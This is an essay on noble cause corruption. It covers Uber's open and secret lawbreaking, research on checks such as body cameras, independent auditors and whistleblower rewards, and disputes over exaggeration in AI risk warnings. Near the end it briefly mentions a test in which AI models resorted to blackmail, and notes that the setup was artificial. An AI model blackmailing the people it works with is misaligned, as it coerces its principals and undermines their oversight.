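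Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal studied companies with something closer to a public mission. In 2019 the heads of 181 large American companies signed a statement promising to serve workers, communities and the environment as well as shareholders. The study found that these companies had broken environmental and labor laws more often than similar companies that did not sign. This suggests that investors and employees shouldn't treat a statement of purpose as a sign of good conduct. But most of the violations came before the statement, so it can't have caused those.

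None of these studies separates companies that exist for a cause from companies that support one alongside their main business. An oil company with a large charitable foundation, for example, can score well on social responsibility.

### The NGO halo effect

Isabel de Bruin Cardoso and colleagues have studied charities and other nongovernmental organizations (NGOs), which exist to serve a mission. They propose an "NGO halo effect", in which people glorify their organization's moral goodness and this leads to misconduct. From interviews with people who know the sector well, they describe three ways this can happen. Staff may think the mission justifies a wrong, feel morally superior and so not bound by other people's rules, or naively assume that colleagues who joined a good cause must be good people who don't need watching.

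Naivety differs from what most accounts of noble cause corruption describe, because the wrongdoer need not believe in the cause and can be a thief who takes advantage of trusting colleagues. An organization can guard against this by auditing everybody, which is much simpler than changing anyone's convictions and doesn't require accusing anyone.

The interviews show what insiders think goes wrong, but the researchers did not compare NGOs with businesses. Fraud statistics do not provide a reliable comparison either. Nonprofits account for about a tenth of the cases that the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners collects from its members around the world, but most are thefts from the organization, and the association does not know how many organizations its members could have investigated.

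## Uber's lawbreaking and the case made for it

The ride-hailing company Uber broke transport laws in many of the cities it entered, and many of those cities then changed their laws to allow its service. Its defenders argued, often correctly, that the old rules protected taxi owners at everyone else's expense. That argument may excuse openly breaking the rules to launch, but it does not excuse deceiving inspectors or obstructing police searches. It is also irrelevant to the data breach that Uber's security chief hid from federal investigators.

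### Launching without permission

In most large cities, drivers needed a special license to carry paying passengers, and few licenses were available. At first, Travis Kalanick, who co-founded Uber and ran it until 2017, complained that rival apps were using unlicensed drivers. In 2013, after most regulators had failed to stop those rivals, he announced that Uber would use unlicensed drivers too.

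*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) uses its title term for running a business in which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. This need not involve breaking the law. Tesla, for example, wanted to sell cars directly to customers, which many states banned, and it persuaded several legislatures to change the rule. Uber usually launched without waiting for the law to change. It cut fares so steeply that it was sometimes in effect paying people to ride, and it hoped to become "too big to ban" before officials acted.

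When officials did act, Uber mobilized its customers. After Virginia ordered Uber to stop operating, the company sent its users there the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds emailed him. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told officials to leave Uber's drivers alone. In 2015 Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limiting Uber's growth in New York. The company added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which showed a 25-minute wait for a car and invited users to sign a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan.

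In France, Uber kept its UberPop service running after a new law made it illegal, and paid the fines of drivers who got caught.

### Greyball and the kill switch

Uber also broke the rules in secret. In 2017 the *New York Times* reporter Mike Isaac revealed a program called Greyball, which showed fake cars to officials trying to catch illegal drivers. According to Axios' *Uber said to use software to foil local regulators* (2017), the company identified these officials partly from their credit cards and how they used the app around city offices. Uber first defended Greyball as protection against fraud, violence and entrapment, but within a week it promised to stop using the program against regulators.

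Uber used both approaches in Portland, Oregon, where it launched without permission in December 2014. It threw a party where guests could send the mayor a postcard, and more than 7,000 people signed its petition in four hours. A city investigation later found that Uber had used Greyball during the same weeks to deny 29 ride requests from enforcement officers.

More evidence came from the Uber Files, internal records from 2013 to 2017 that Mark MacGann, once the company's chief lobbyist in Europe, leaked to the *Guardian* in 2022. The newspaper shared them with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). The records show that Uber used a "kill switch" during raids in at least six countries, including France and India, to cut office computers off from the company's servers. "Please hit the kill switch ASAP," Kalanick wrote during a raid in Amsterdam. Raids were so frequent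 that staff had a manual for them. The *Sun Journal* reports that it had 66 bullet points, including one to put the officials in a meeting room with no files.

Kalanick's spokeswoman said the system deleted no data, protected privacy and intellectual property, and had been approved by Uber's lawyers. A company can have good reasons to keep a search within its legal limits, but MacGann wrote during one Paris raid that the police "won't be able to get much if anything", which suggests the purpose was to hide evidence. Uber has since said the software "should never have been used to thwart legitimate regulatory action", according to ITPro's *Uber 'kill switch' blocked authorities from IT systems*.

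### Lobbying and the message about violence

The leaked records also describe a proposed budget of $90 million for lobbying and related work in 2016, and more than 100 meetings with public officials between 2014 and 2016. In October 2015, after the authorities in Marseille partly suspended Uber's main service, a lobbyist for the company asked Emmanuel Macron, then a minister, for help. Hours later the authorities said they would revise the suspension order. Uber denies that Macron gave it special treatment, and the timing alone does not prove that he did.

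In early 2016, taxi drivers in Paris attacked Uber cars, and Kalanick wanted the company's supporters to hold a counter-demonstration. MacGann replied that his team would look at "effective civil disobedience" while keeping people safe. Kalanick answered, "I think it's worth it. Violence guarantee[s] success." In the same exchange, he also said that a crowd of 50,000 riders would be safe from attack and agreed that the place and setup needed thought (Fortune, 2022).

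His spokeswoman said he had never suggested that Uber should take advantage of violence at the expense of drivers' safety, and she questioned whether the documents were authentic. The remark about the crowd partly supports her reply, because it suggests that he expected the crowd's size to protect people. His words about violence are still hard to read innocently. The records also show other executives discussing whether to leak details of a near-fatal stabbing to turn opinion against taxi drivers.

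### The hidden data breach

Joe Sullivan became Uber's security chief in 2015, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating how the company protected personal data after a breach in 2014. According to the Ninth Circuit appeals court's ruling in *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), Sullivan testified to the FTC about Uber's security, and then, in October 2016, hackers got in by much the same route as in the 2014 breach and downloaded the names and driver's license numbers of about 600,000 people.

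Nobody at Uber told the FTC. Sullivan and his colleagues tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign an agreement that described the theft as security research. He then approved statements telling the FTC that the company's stored data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it was unencrypted. When Dara Khosrowshahi replaced Kalanick in 2017, Sullivan told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi later learned the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

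A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. He received probation and 200 hours of community service, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The appeals court upheld the conviction, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for June 29 shows that the justices refused to hear his case.

The cover-up looks more like fear of exposure than noble cause corruption. Sullivan and his team knew news of the breach would "play very badly" after what Uber had told the FTC. Before the breach became public, Barry and Pollman had warned that the company's aggressive lobbying tactics were spreading to other parts of its business. The cover-up fits their warning but doesn't prove them right, since a company that had never broken a taxi law might also have hidden a breach.

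### The best case for Uber

The moral case for Uber begins with the argument that taxi rules served license owners at passengers' expense. New York had about 12,000 taxi licenses, called medallions, and added only about 1,000 in 75 years. Medallion owners gained a great deal from this scarcity and had a strong reason to lobby for it. Passengers faced higher fares and longer waits, but the loss to each was small, and hardly anyone chooses a mayor on that basis. Barry and Pollman explain that such rules can survive for decades even when they do more harm than good. Uber put almost 12,000 more cars on New York's streets in four years.

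On this view, asking permission first would have failed, because people don't campaign for a service they have never used, but riders who had tried Uber wanted to keep it. In 2016 a team of economists that included an Uber employee estimated that Uber's cheapest service had been worth $6.8 billion more to American riders in one year than they paid for it. Many drivers valued being able to choose their hours. California created a legal category for ride-hailing companies in 2013, and most other states eventually passed laws that allowed them. Uber's defenders can argue from these laws that voters knew about the lawbreaking and approved it after the fact.

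The case is weaker for drivers than for riders. Uber attracted drivers with bonuses, then cut the bonuses and took a larger share of fares. One London driver told the *Guardian* that he made about $23,000 in a year of 40- to 50-hour weeks. Taxi owners who had obeyed the law and borrowed heavily to buy medallions lost much of their money. Uber also pushed for less insurance and looser background checks than regulators wanted, though these rules protect passengers as well as taxi owners.

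### Was it civil disobedience?

Others at Uber besides MacGann described its fights in moral terms. One of the company's 14 official values under Kalanick was "principled confrontation", roughly the idea that it should take on institutions that blocked progress.

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of when civil disobedience is justified in a democracy. The person must have already tried lawful means, act openly and peacefully, and accept the penalty. The same test applies to people who blockade AI companies. The table applies two of these conditions to Uber and also shows whether each act challenged a law that Uber could call unjust.

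| What Uber did | Was it open? | Did Uber accept the penalty? | Did it challenge an unjust law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched without permission | Yes | Partly; it paid fines and carried on | Arguably, the limits on taxi licenses |
| Showed inspectors a false app | No | No | Only by shielding the illegal service |
| Cut off computers during raids | No | No | No |
| Hid the 2016 breach | No | No | No |

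Even Uber's open launches only partly meet the test for civil disobedience. Accepting punishment is meant to show respect for the law in general, and Uber treated fines more like a business expense. The police stopped drivers rather than executives. Barry and Pollman quote a technology investor, Yishan Wong, who thought that executives who break minor laws to build a valuable business risk little more than the failure of the company. There were exceptions, such as in 2016, when a French court fined two Uber executives as well as the company.

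Uber rarely treated lawbreaking as a last resort either. When a consultant asked for guidance on launching in Poland, MacGann told him that "basically Uber launches" and the legal trouble follows. Uber had access to ordinary politics, since it could afford a $90 million influence campaign, although defenders can point out that the taxi lobby had blocked reform for decades.

An act that fails Rawls's test is not necessarily wrong. The philosopher Candice Delmas has argued that secret lawbreaking can be justified too, and the Americans who hid people escaping from slavery are an example. But they needed secrecy to save people from a terrible injustice. A shortage of taxis is a much smaller wrong, and Uber's riders were free to vote and petition against it.

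Secrecy also makes lawbreaking worse for public debate. When Uber launched openly in Portland, the city could argue back, take the company to court or change the rule. Greyball made it harder for the city to learn what was happening on its streets, so officials and voters had less information to decide whether Uber was right.

### Principle or profit?

If Uber's leaders had mainly cared about ending unfair limits on competition, they would have opposed them even when it cost Uber money. But when its rival Lyft arrived in New York, Uber falsely told its drivers that city rules barred them from working for both companies. Kalanick's change of policy in 2013 also looks more like a response to competitors than a stand on principle. Some staff did not pretend to have a legal argument. The head of global communications wrote "We're just fucking illegal" to a colleague during disputes in Thailand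 and India.

In 2017 a review led by Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, advised Uber to drop values that were redundant or that people had used to justify bad behavior, including "principled confrontation." The recommendation doesn't show that everyone at Uber was cynical, because a slogan can be an excuse for some employees and a real motive for others.

MacGann seems to have believed at least part of the case. A separate Fortune article (2022) quotes him telling the *Guardian* "I am partly responsible", because he had assured governments that drivers would benefit. He came to think that Uber had sold people a lie. His account calls for some caution because he had been in a legal dispute with the company over pay, but the documents he leaked support much of it. A lobbyist who believed what he was saying was probably more useful to Uber than a cynic would have been.

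The principle was probably both sincerely held by some people and convenient for the company. Barry and Pollman call businesses like Uber "profit-seeking actors" that want the best result for themselves, even when they are fighting a bad law. It is hard to find a case where Uber gave up much money for the principle.

### When the law gives way

Napster, a music-sharing service, and Aereo, a television start-up, also built businesses of doubtful legality, and both went bankrupt, so Uber's success does not show that breaking the law usually works. Uber itself sometimes lost. France shut down UberPop, and New York limited new ride-hailing licenses in 2018, three years after de Blasio's defeat. London refused to renew Uber's license in 2017, partly because of how the company had explained Greyball, though a court gave it a short new license the next year.

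The governments that gave way legalized ride-hailing but not Uber's deception. The deception may still have helped Uber, because each time an inspector failed to catch a driver, the company had more time to become popular. Other founders could reasonably conclude that secret evasion works if it lasts long enough, particularly since Kalanick never faced charges over the kill switch.

A change in the law is also limited evidence that the lawbreaker was right. Barry and Pollman think public support is usually a good sign, but not when the costs fall on outsiders or when people don't understand the risks. Their example is a town whose voters happily let a local company pollute a river that flows to other cities. Popular AI products could raise the same problem, because an AI catastrophe would also kill people who had never used them.

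## What is known about checks on well-meant misconduct

Researchers have tested many checks on misconduct by police officers and companies, but almost none of their studies recorded why people broke the rules. In trials of police cameras they counted uses of force and complaints, and in studies of whistleblower rewards they counted accounting frauds. They must therefore mostly infer how well any check would work on people who lie for a good cause. The inference is safest for checks in which an outsider verifies the facts, because these do not depend on the wrongdoer's conscience.

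### Body-worn cameras

Body-worn cameras have had more rigorous tests than any other check on police. In an early trial in Rialto, California, in 2012, researchers randomly assigned cameras to some police shifts. Officers used force half as many times on those shifts as on the others, according to Inlander's *A Big Test of Police Body Cameras Defies Expectations*, but only 54 officers took part.

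Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, describe a much larger trial with 2,224 officers in Washington, DC. They randomly assigned 1,189 to wear cameras and tracked everyone for at least seven months. The officers with cameras used force slightly more often, by 74 incidents per 1,000 officers a year, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 97 fewer to 245 more. Complaints did not reliably change either. About a third of calls brought a mix of officers with and without cameras, so a colleague's camera may have restrained officers who had none, which could have hidden an effect. But force and complaints did not change in either group when the department introduced the cameras.

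Reviews that combine many studies are only a little more favorable. Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020) pooled 30 studies in *Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior* and found 16.6 percent fewer complaints with cameras (confidence interval 0.7 to 30 percent fewer). Officers may have behaved better, or people with weak complaints may have dropped them, knowing there was a recording. Police use of force was 6.8 percent lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Cameras seemed to reduce force more where departments gave officers little choice about when to record.

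Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, reviewed 18 American studies of reforms meant to reduce police use of force, ten of them about cameras. Force fell by 11 percent on average and complaints by 18 percent, but neither result was statistically significant. They predict that the effect of a similar reform elsewhere could range from a 35 percent cut in force to a 22 percent increase. Force and complaints together fell by 31 percent where officers had volunteered and by 8 percent where the reform was mandatory. The 31 percent figure comes from only two camera trials, and the difference could be chance. A real difference would be discouraging, because an officer who thinks the rules protect criminals is unlikely to volunteer.

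None of this shows whether cameras reduce lying. A recording of a street search would contradict an officer who testified that the suspect had dropped the drugs, as in New York's "dropsy" cases. But the officer has to switch the camera on, and somebody has to compare the recording with his testimony. The College of Policing's *Body-worn cameras* (2021), a British summary updated in October 2026, notes that in most studies of court outcomes, researchers could not tell whether officers had captured footage or whether anyone had used it.

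Police also usually control the footage. *Do body cameras change police behaviour?* (Cain, 2026) reports that officers in the Australian state of Victoria failed to switch on their cameras in nearly 18 percent of the incidents that required it. In New South Wales, an investigation found that an officer had destroyed two cameras after using excessive force. In another case there, police cleared the officer involved even though they had footage that appeared to show officers assaulting a man, and a magistrate had found that some officers had deliberately colluded.

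### Other checks on police

Recording interrogations has a narrower purpose, and some experimental evidence supports it. In 2014 Saul Kassin and colleagues had 61 police investigators question a mock suspect about a staged crime, and told a random half of them that a camera was running. Those who knew were less likely to play down the seriousness of the crime, which is a common way to get a confession. They were also better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones. A complete recording should also make it hard to invent a confession, as the Sydney officers did when they "verballed" suspects. It would not stop a detective from planting evidence, such as a glove, before the interrogation.

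Departments can also train officers to stop their colleagues. The Police Foundation (2021) traces this training to New Orleans, where the police department taught officers how to intervene and adopted protections for those who did. More than 400 American agencies have adopted a successor program, but Georgetown University's *Active Bystandership for Law Enforcement (ABLE) Project* presents little rigorous evidence that the program changes what officers do. A randomized trial is in progress. The training might help the detective's partner if he thinks planting evidence is wrong but is afraid to speak up. It would help much less if the partner agrees that any means of putting the killer in prison is justified.

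Civilian oversight takes some decisions away from colleagues. In a 2016 study of eight American cities, William Terrill and Jason Ingram found that departments upheld more complaints where civilians reviewed the decisions of internal investigators. This suggests the civilians made investigators less lenient, though it doesn't show that officers behaved better.

The federal government can also investigate a police department and negotiate a consent decree, a reform agreement that a court enforces, usually with an independent monitor's help. Jefferys and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Li Sian Goh that linked more intense federal oversight to 30 percent fewer fatal shootings by police. Because departments can't be randomly assigned to oversight, other changes in those cities may explain part of the drop. Martinelli argues that officers are tempted into noble cause corruption when they see no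 administrative accountability, and a court can provide that accountability where supervisors haven't. But federal oversight depends on politics. In May 2025 the Justice Department moved to drop the agreements it had negotiated with Minneapolis and Louisville.

### Checks on companies

The best evidence on auditors comes from a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly chose half of 473 factories, assigned them auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less, according to results published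 in 2013.

The motive at the factories was ordinary, since pollution controls cost money. But the new arrangement should work just as well on a manager who hides bad results for the sake of a mission, because the auditor's income does not depend on pleasing the manager. Getting statements directly from the bank would have protected Bitwise's investors in the same way.

Employees often know about fraud before any auditor does. In 2010 Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, more than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission did. In 82 percent of the cases where the employee was named, the employee reported being fired, forced out or given different duties. Financial rewards seemed to encourage reporting. In health care, where people who report fraud against the government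 can receive a share of the money recovered, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

Since 2010 the SEC has paid informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties in large cases. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) estimated that this program reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12 to 22 percent. They compared companies newly exposed to such rewards with companies already covered by similar state laws. This is better evidence than a simple comparison before and after the law changed, though it was not an experiment.

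Rewards for whistleblowers have an advantage against wrongdoing for a cause, because only one colleague has to disagree and report it. However, the SEC pays only for information about violations of securities law that lead to penalties. An employee who reveals that a charity has exaggerated its results may get no reward and may anger people who believe in its work.

Internal reporting lines let employees raise concerns without going to the government. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied records from the largest provider of such systems in the United States and found that companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. The reports may have allowed managers to fix problems early, or companies where employees dare to complain may be better run in other ways. A reporting line is little use if it leads back to the wrongdoer, as Theranos's laboratory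 staff found when they took their concerns to Holmes and Balwani.

The evidence on independent directors is older and weaker. In 1996 Mark Beasley compared 75 companies that had committed accounting fraud with 75 similar companies that had not, and found that the fraudulent companies had a smaller share of outside directors. But outside directors know only what they are told unless they look for themselves. Bitwise's board relied on the founders for its financial information, so even a fully independent board could not have corrected the founders.

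Ethics codes seem to matter little unless companies enforce them, according to a 2010 meta-analysis of unethical decisions at work by Jennifer Kish-Gephart and colleagues. Simple moral reminders are also unreliable. A 2008 experiment by Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely suggested that people cheat less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, but 19 laboratories repeated it in 2018 and found no such effect overall. More specific commitments may do better. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues tested 21 honesty oaths on more than 21,000 people who could underreport income in an online game, and about half of the oaths reduced cheating. Participants in that study could cheat only to gain money for themselves, and they had no reason to think that honesty would harm anybody.

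### Justifying the method or the result

Most of these checks make people answer to somebody for what they do. Psychologists have found that the effect on people's thinking depends heavily on the audience.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four political issues, including capital punishment. Some expected their answers to stay anonymous. Others expected to justify their views to another participant. The researchers told some of this second group that the other participant was liberal, told some that the participant was conservative, and told the rest nothing. People who knew the other participant's views shifted their own toward them. Those who were told nothing thought more self-critically, because they had to prepare for objections from any side. But when people had already committed to a position,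 having to justify it made them spend most of their effort defending it.

Tetlock told Beck (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. For accountability to help, he thinks, people need to know before they decide that they will answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know. They also need to feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. Almost none of these conditions hold for an inquiry after a failure or for a founder's report to a board she chose herself.

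It also matters whether people have to justify their results or their methods. Planting a glove helps a detective who is judged only on convictions, but it creates a problem for him if he has to explain how he found it. Some evidence supports asking about methods. Pitesa and Thau (2013), in *Masters of the universe*, ran three studies in which people made financial decisions with other people's money. Those with more power acted more selfishly, but having to justify how they reached their decisions reduced selfish choices and limited the effect of power. These studies are closer to misconduct than most accountability research, though the selfish choices served the decision maker rather than a cause.

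The other evidence is mostly about how well people perform, and it is mixed. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) pooled nine experiments with 1,080 people and found no overall difference between answering for the method and answering for the result. Answering for the method worked better on simple tasks, and answering for the result worked better on complex ones. In a forecasting experiment described in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, people who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered for the method alone. An influential 1992 finding was that having to justify the method makes people less likely to put more money into a failing plan. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one attempt to repeat it, which failed even though the researchers made the pressure to justify the method stronger than in the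 original.

Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out another difficulty. In most of these experiments, participants who had to justify their method did not know which methods the evaluators preferred, so they had to think hard about what would withstand criticism. Employees usually do know, so they can follow the approved procedure even when it is a bad one, and stop thinking about whether it makes sense.

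A dishonest person can also lie about the method. The detective can write that he found the glove during a routine search, and that will satisfy anyone who reads only his report. Asking about the method therefore works best when the reviewer can check the answer, for example against a recording of the search.

### Visibility and moral licensing

Making everything more visible may not always reduce misconduct, even if secrecy makes misconduct easier. In the licensing experiments, the effect survived correction for publication bias only when somebody was clearly watching. If that result holds up in larger experiments, publicizing people's good deeds could make them feel that their good reputation allows them to behave worse.

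This is a reason to be careful about which conduct others observe. An inspector who checks the accounts sees the conduct that might be wrong and is likely to catch fraud, whereas a company that celebrates its employees' volunteering only shows everybody their good deeds. Inspectors who know nothing about a person's good record might also help, since they have given no credit for it, but the licensing experiments did not test this. Licensing probably matters less than the risk of being caught, because the wrongs that people seem to license in front of others are minor, and somebody planning a serious fraud has far more to fear from an inspector than to gain from a good reputation.

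### Which checks fit which causes

Reminding people of a rule may help those who accept it but have found an excuse for breaking it, but it should do little for those who think the rule is wrong. The table matches checks to the problems they should address. Most of the matches are inferences from the theories.

| Check | What it should counter | What could defeat it | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
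| Verification by someone the organization does not choose or pay | Secret wrongdoing, whatever the motive | Forged records; a verifier who shares the cause | A randomized trial on factory pollution |
| Recording | Secret wrongdoing that happens on camera | Cameras switched off; nobody reviews the footage | Many randomized trials, with no clear effect on police force |
| Rewards and protection for informants | Wrongdoing that several people know about | Colleagues who all approve; wrongs that break no law | Comparisons of companies |
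| Training colleagues to step in | Silence caused by fear or loyalty | Colleagues who approve | Little so far; a randomized trial is in progress |
| Oaths, reminders and plain words for the harm | Moral disengagement | A belief that the rule is wrong | Conflicting experiments on small-scale cheating |
| Justifying a plan in advance to people whose views are unknown | Overconfidence about which outcome is right | A commitment already made | Experiments on thinking, not honesty |
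| Giving the decision to someone new | Escalation of commitment | A successor who also hates to waste past spending | Conflicting experiments on investment |

Outside verification comes first because it requires the least knowledge of motives. An auditor can compare a company's claimed cash with the bank's records without knowing whether the founder is greedy or devoted. The other checks depend more on identifying the motive correctly. For example, a new manager might end a project that survived only because of its founder's pride, but would continue a fraud if the whole staff thought the mission justified it.

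Reminding people of the rule may still be worth trying, since it takes little effort and moral questions reduced support for lynching in the Mexico City survey. Reminding them of the mission could make misconduct more likely.

### Overseers who share the mission

A check can fail because the people in charge of it want the same result as the wrongdoer. A police captain who thinks the courts are too lenient may not ask how incriminating evidence got into a suspect's car. Experts who work with charities describe a more innocent version, in which staff assume that colleagues who joined a good cause don't need watching.

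Loyalty can affect people's judgment even when they are not being dishonest. *Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment in which advertising agency staff took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasize the most accurate information, but it could also lead them to emphasize whatever was acceptable to the group they answered to. This fits Tetlock's finding that people shift toward an audience's views when they know what those views are. A safety reviewer who answers only to the people building a product might do the same.

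Overseers who don't share the cause can also make matters worse. In *Over-Accountability*, Gersen and Stephenson (2014) argue that even rational overseers will sometimes reward bad actions over good ones when they have too little information. For example, a donor may see how many people a charity claims to have helped but not how it counted them. The donor then gives more to the charity that exaggerates, and an honest competitor learns that accuracy costs it money. More frequent reports of the same unchecked numbers would strengthen the incentive to exaggerate.

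These failures suggest that at least some overseers should not depend on the mission's success for their income or standing. Those overseers also need enough expertise to understand the work, which can be hard to find outside the field. One compromise is to have an independent auditor collect the evidence and sympathetic experts interpret it, so that the experts' hopes cannot affect the raw numbers.

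### What the checks cost

Rules that prevent unjustified exceptions also prevent some justified ones. *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) distinguishes between following rules too closely and straying too far from them. Making people more afraid of one error can push them into the other. An officer who fears any complaint may use force wrongly less often, but may also hesitate to use it when somebody's life is at stake.

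A restriction can also backfire by removing a less harmful option. Jefferys and colleagues cite a study of a federal court ruling that sharply limited when officers could use Tasers. Police shootings rose by an estimated 2.9 a month in the affected states, presumably because some officers used a gun when they would otherwise have used a Taser.

Outside investigations can do more harm. In 2020 Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer reported that most investigations of American police departments did not increase crime. But in five cities where the investigation followed a widely publicized use of deadly force, they estimated almost 900 additional homicides over two years. They attributed this mainly to officers having much less contact with the public. Anger over the original incidents may also have contributed.

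Constant checking can also offend the people being checked. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock describe research in which people reacted badly to controls that treated them as lazy or incompetent. Employees who joined because of the mission might resent such controls more than most. Applying the same checks to everyone, including the founders, would at least avoid singling anybody out.

A rule can avoid some harm by allowing exceptions that are made openly. For example, American police can enter a home without a warrant in an emergency, but may have to justify the entry to a judge afterwards. An officer who hears screams can therefore go in to save a life without breaking the rule, but he has to say what he did and why. The detective with the glove could not do that without revealing his misconduct.

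## Exaggeration and honesty in warnings about AI

Some critics accuse people who warn about AI of exaggerating the danger to win money or regulation, while others accuse them of playing it down to seem respectable. Both charges are hard to prove because they depend on what the speaker privately believes. One well-documented dispute concerned a test in which AI models resorted to blackmail. The researchers disclosed how artificial their setup was, but a business leader worried about AI and a government adviser then misdescribed the test on television.

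### Exaggeration, alarm, error and simplification

Strategic exaggeration is claiming more than one believes in order to persuade. For example, an advocate might believe the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5 percent but tell a senator that one is likely, because she thinks her real estimate would not hold his attention. A detective does the same if he doubts a fingerprint match but tells a jury it is certain.

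An advocate who says the chance of an AI catastrophe is 90 percent, and believes it, is sincerely alarmed, even if she is badly wrong. If she misreads a study and repeats what she thought it said, she has made an honest mistake.

Simplification is harder to judge. The first advocate believes that "AI could kill everyone" is true, but she may know that the senator will think she means a probability much higher than 5 percent. According to Chicago Booth, the researchers Huppert and Levine define dishonesty as "communicating in a way that fosters false beliefs in others", which can include dodging a question as well as lying. By that standard, her simplification is dishonest if she expects the misunderstanding and doesn't correct it.

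### Two cases from climate advocacy

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described this problem to *Discover* magazine in 1989. He said scientists owe the public the whole truth, including their doubts, but also want to prevent a disaster, which requires media coverage. So, he said, they have to "offer up scary scenarios" and "make little mention of any doubts we might have". He called this a "double ethical bind". He said each scientist had to find a balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both."

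Critics have often quoted these remarks as advice to exaggerate. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon, writing in the American Physical Society's newspaper, quoted Schneider as saying that scientists "should consider stretching the truth". Schneider had never said it, and Simon told the editor so after the issue went to print. In his reply, Schneider complained that even people who quoted his real words usually left out the last line. He said he had been objecting to news coverage that leaves no time for caveats, and he rejected the idea that ends justify means. He recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, backed by longer articles and books that included the caveats.

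The missing line matters, but the difficulty remains. A scientist who barely mentions her doubts leaves listeners more confident than she is, and few people who hear a short clip go on to read the book.

In 2012, Peter Gleick, a climate researcher, admitted that he had used a false identity to get internal documents from the Heartland Institute, a conservative organization that supported prominent climate skeptics, and had then sent them anonymously to journalists and bloggers. His deception fits the definition of noble cause corruption well, since it served his cause and brought him no obvious private gain. He apologized and said that frustration with attacks on climate science had blinded his judgment.

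Scientific American's *Should Global-Warming Activists Lie to Defend Their Cause?* describes how Gleick's own side reacted. The journalist Andy Revkin said Gleick had destroyed his credibility and set back the prospects for rational debate. The blogger Joe Romm called Gleick's act a serious lapse, but also demanded that Revkin apologize for quoting sources Romm considered discredited. John Horgan, who wrote the article, thought the lie might have been morally right but would confirm skeptics' suspicions of environmentalists. These were predictions, and none of the three measured what the public thought.

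### The charge of fearmongering

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's lead adviser on AI, responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending regulation to suit a company, for example by supporting safety rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the charge, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

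The dispute resumed in September 2026, after researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and drew new attention to AI reform. "I think this is becoming a panic," Sacks said in an interview reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He also suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" the resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). When Anthropic listed its shares that November, Wilcox accused the company of amplifying fears to rig the industry's rules in its favor (2026, *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*).

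A company can profit from a rule and still believe in the danger the rule addresses. To show strategic exaggeration, critics would need something like private messages in which the company's leaders call the danger small. Likewise, the resignation's usefulness to the campaign for regulation is no evidence that anybody staged it, because a sincere resignation would have helped just as much.

Albergotti (2026) makes a different criticism in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, arguing that people who blindly believe warnings of extinction may miss other dangers, such as economic upheaval. This could be true even if every warning is sincere.

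### The charge of understatement

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023), of the AI company Conjecture, made the opposite accusation in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They wrote that many people in AI safety privately wanted to stop all progress toward AI that matches people's general abilities, and saw more than a 10 percent chance that everyone would die otherwise, but supported milder measures in public. Their main example was responsible scaling policies, under which companies keep building more capable systems but promise to add safeguards along the way. Because insiders praised these policies more loudly than they called for a halt, Leahy and Alfour kept hearing that they were a minority in their own field. They called this lying for personal gain, because it preserved the insiders' influence.

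Their evidence was mostly private conversations, which outsiders cannot check. Their claim has some support from a participant in a discussion of *Safety researchers should take public stance*, who wrote that people at AI labs tend to be "cagier and less blunt" than they should be.

Readers objected mainly to the word "lying". One replied that a person who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing. Alfour said in *On Lies and Liars* that he was disappointed with readers who argued that lies of omission are not lies. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a former Conjecture employee agreed that silence makes honesty harder for others, but said that since moving to Washington she had grown more sympathetic to people who work with government.

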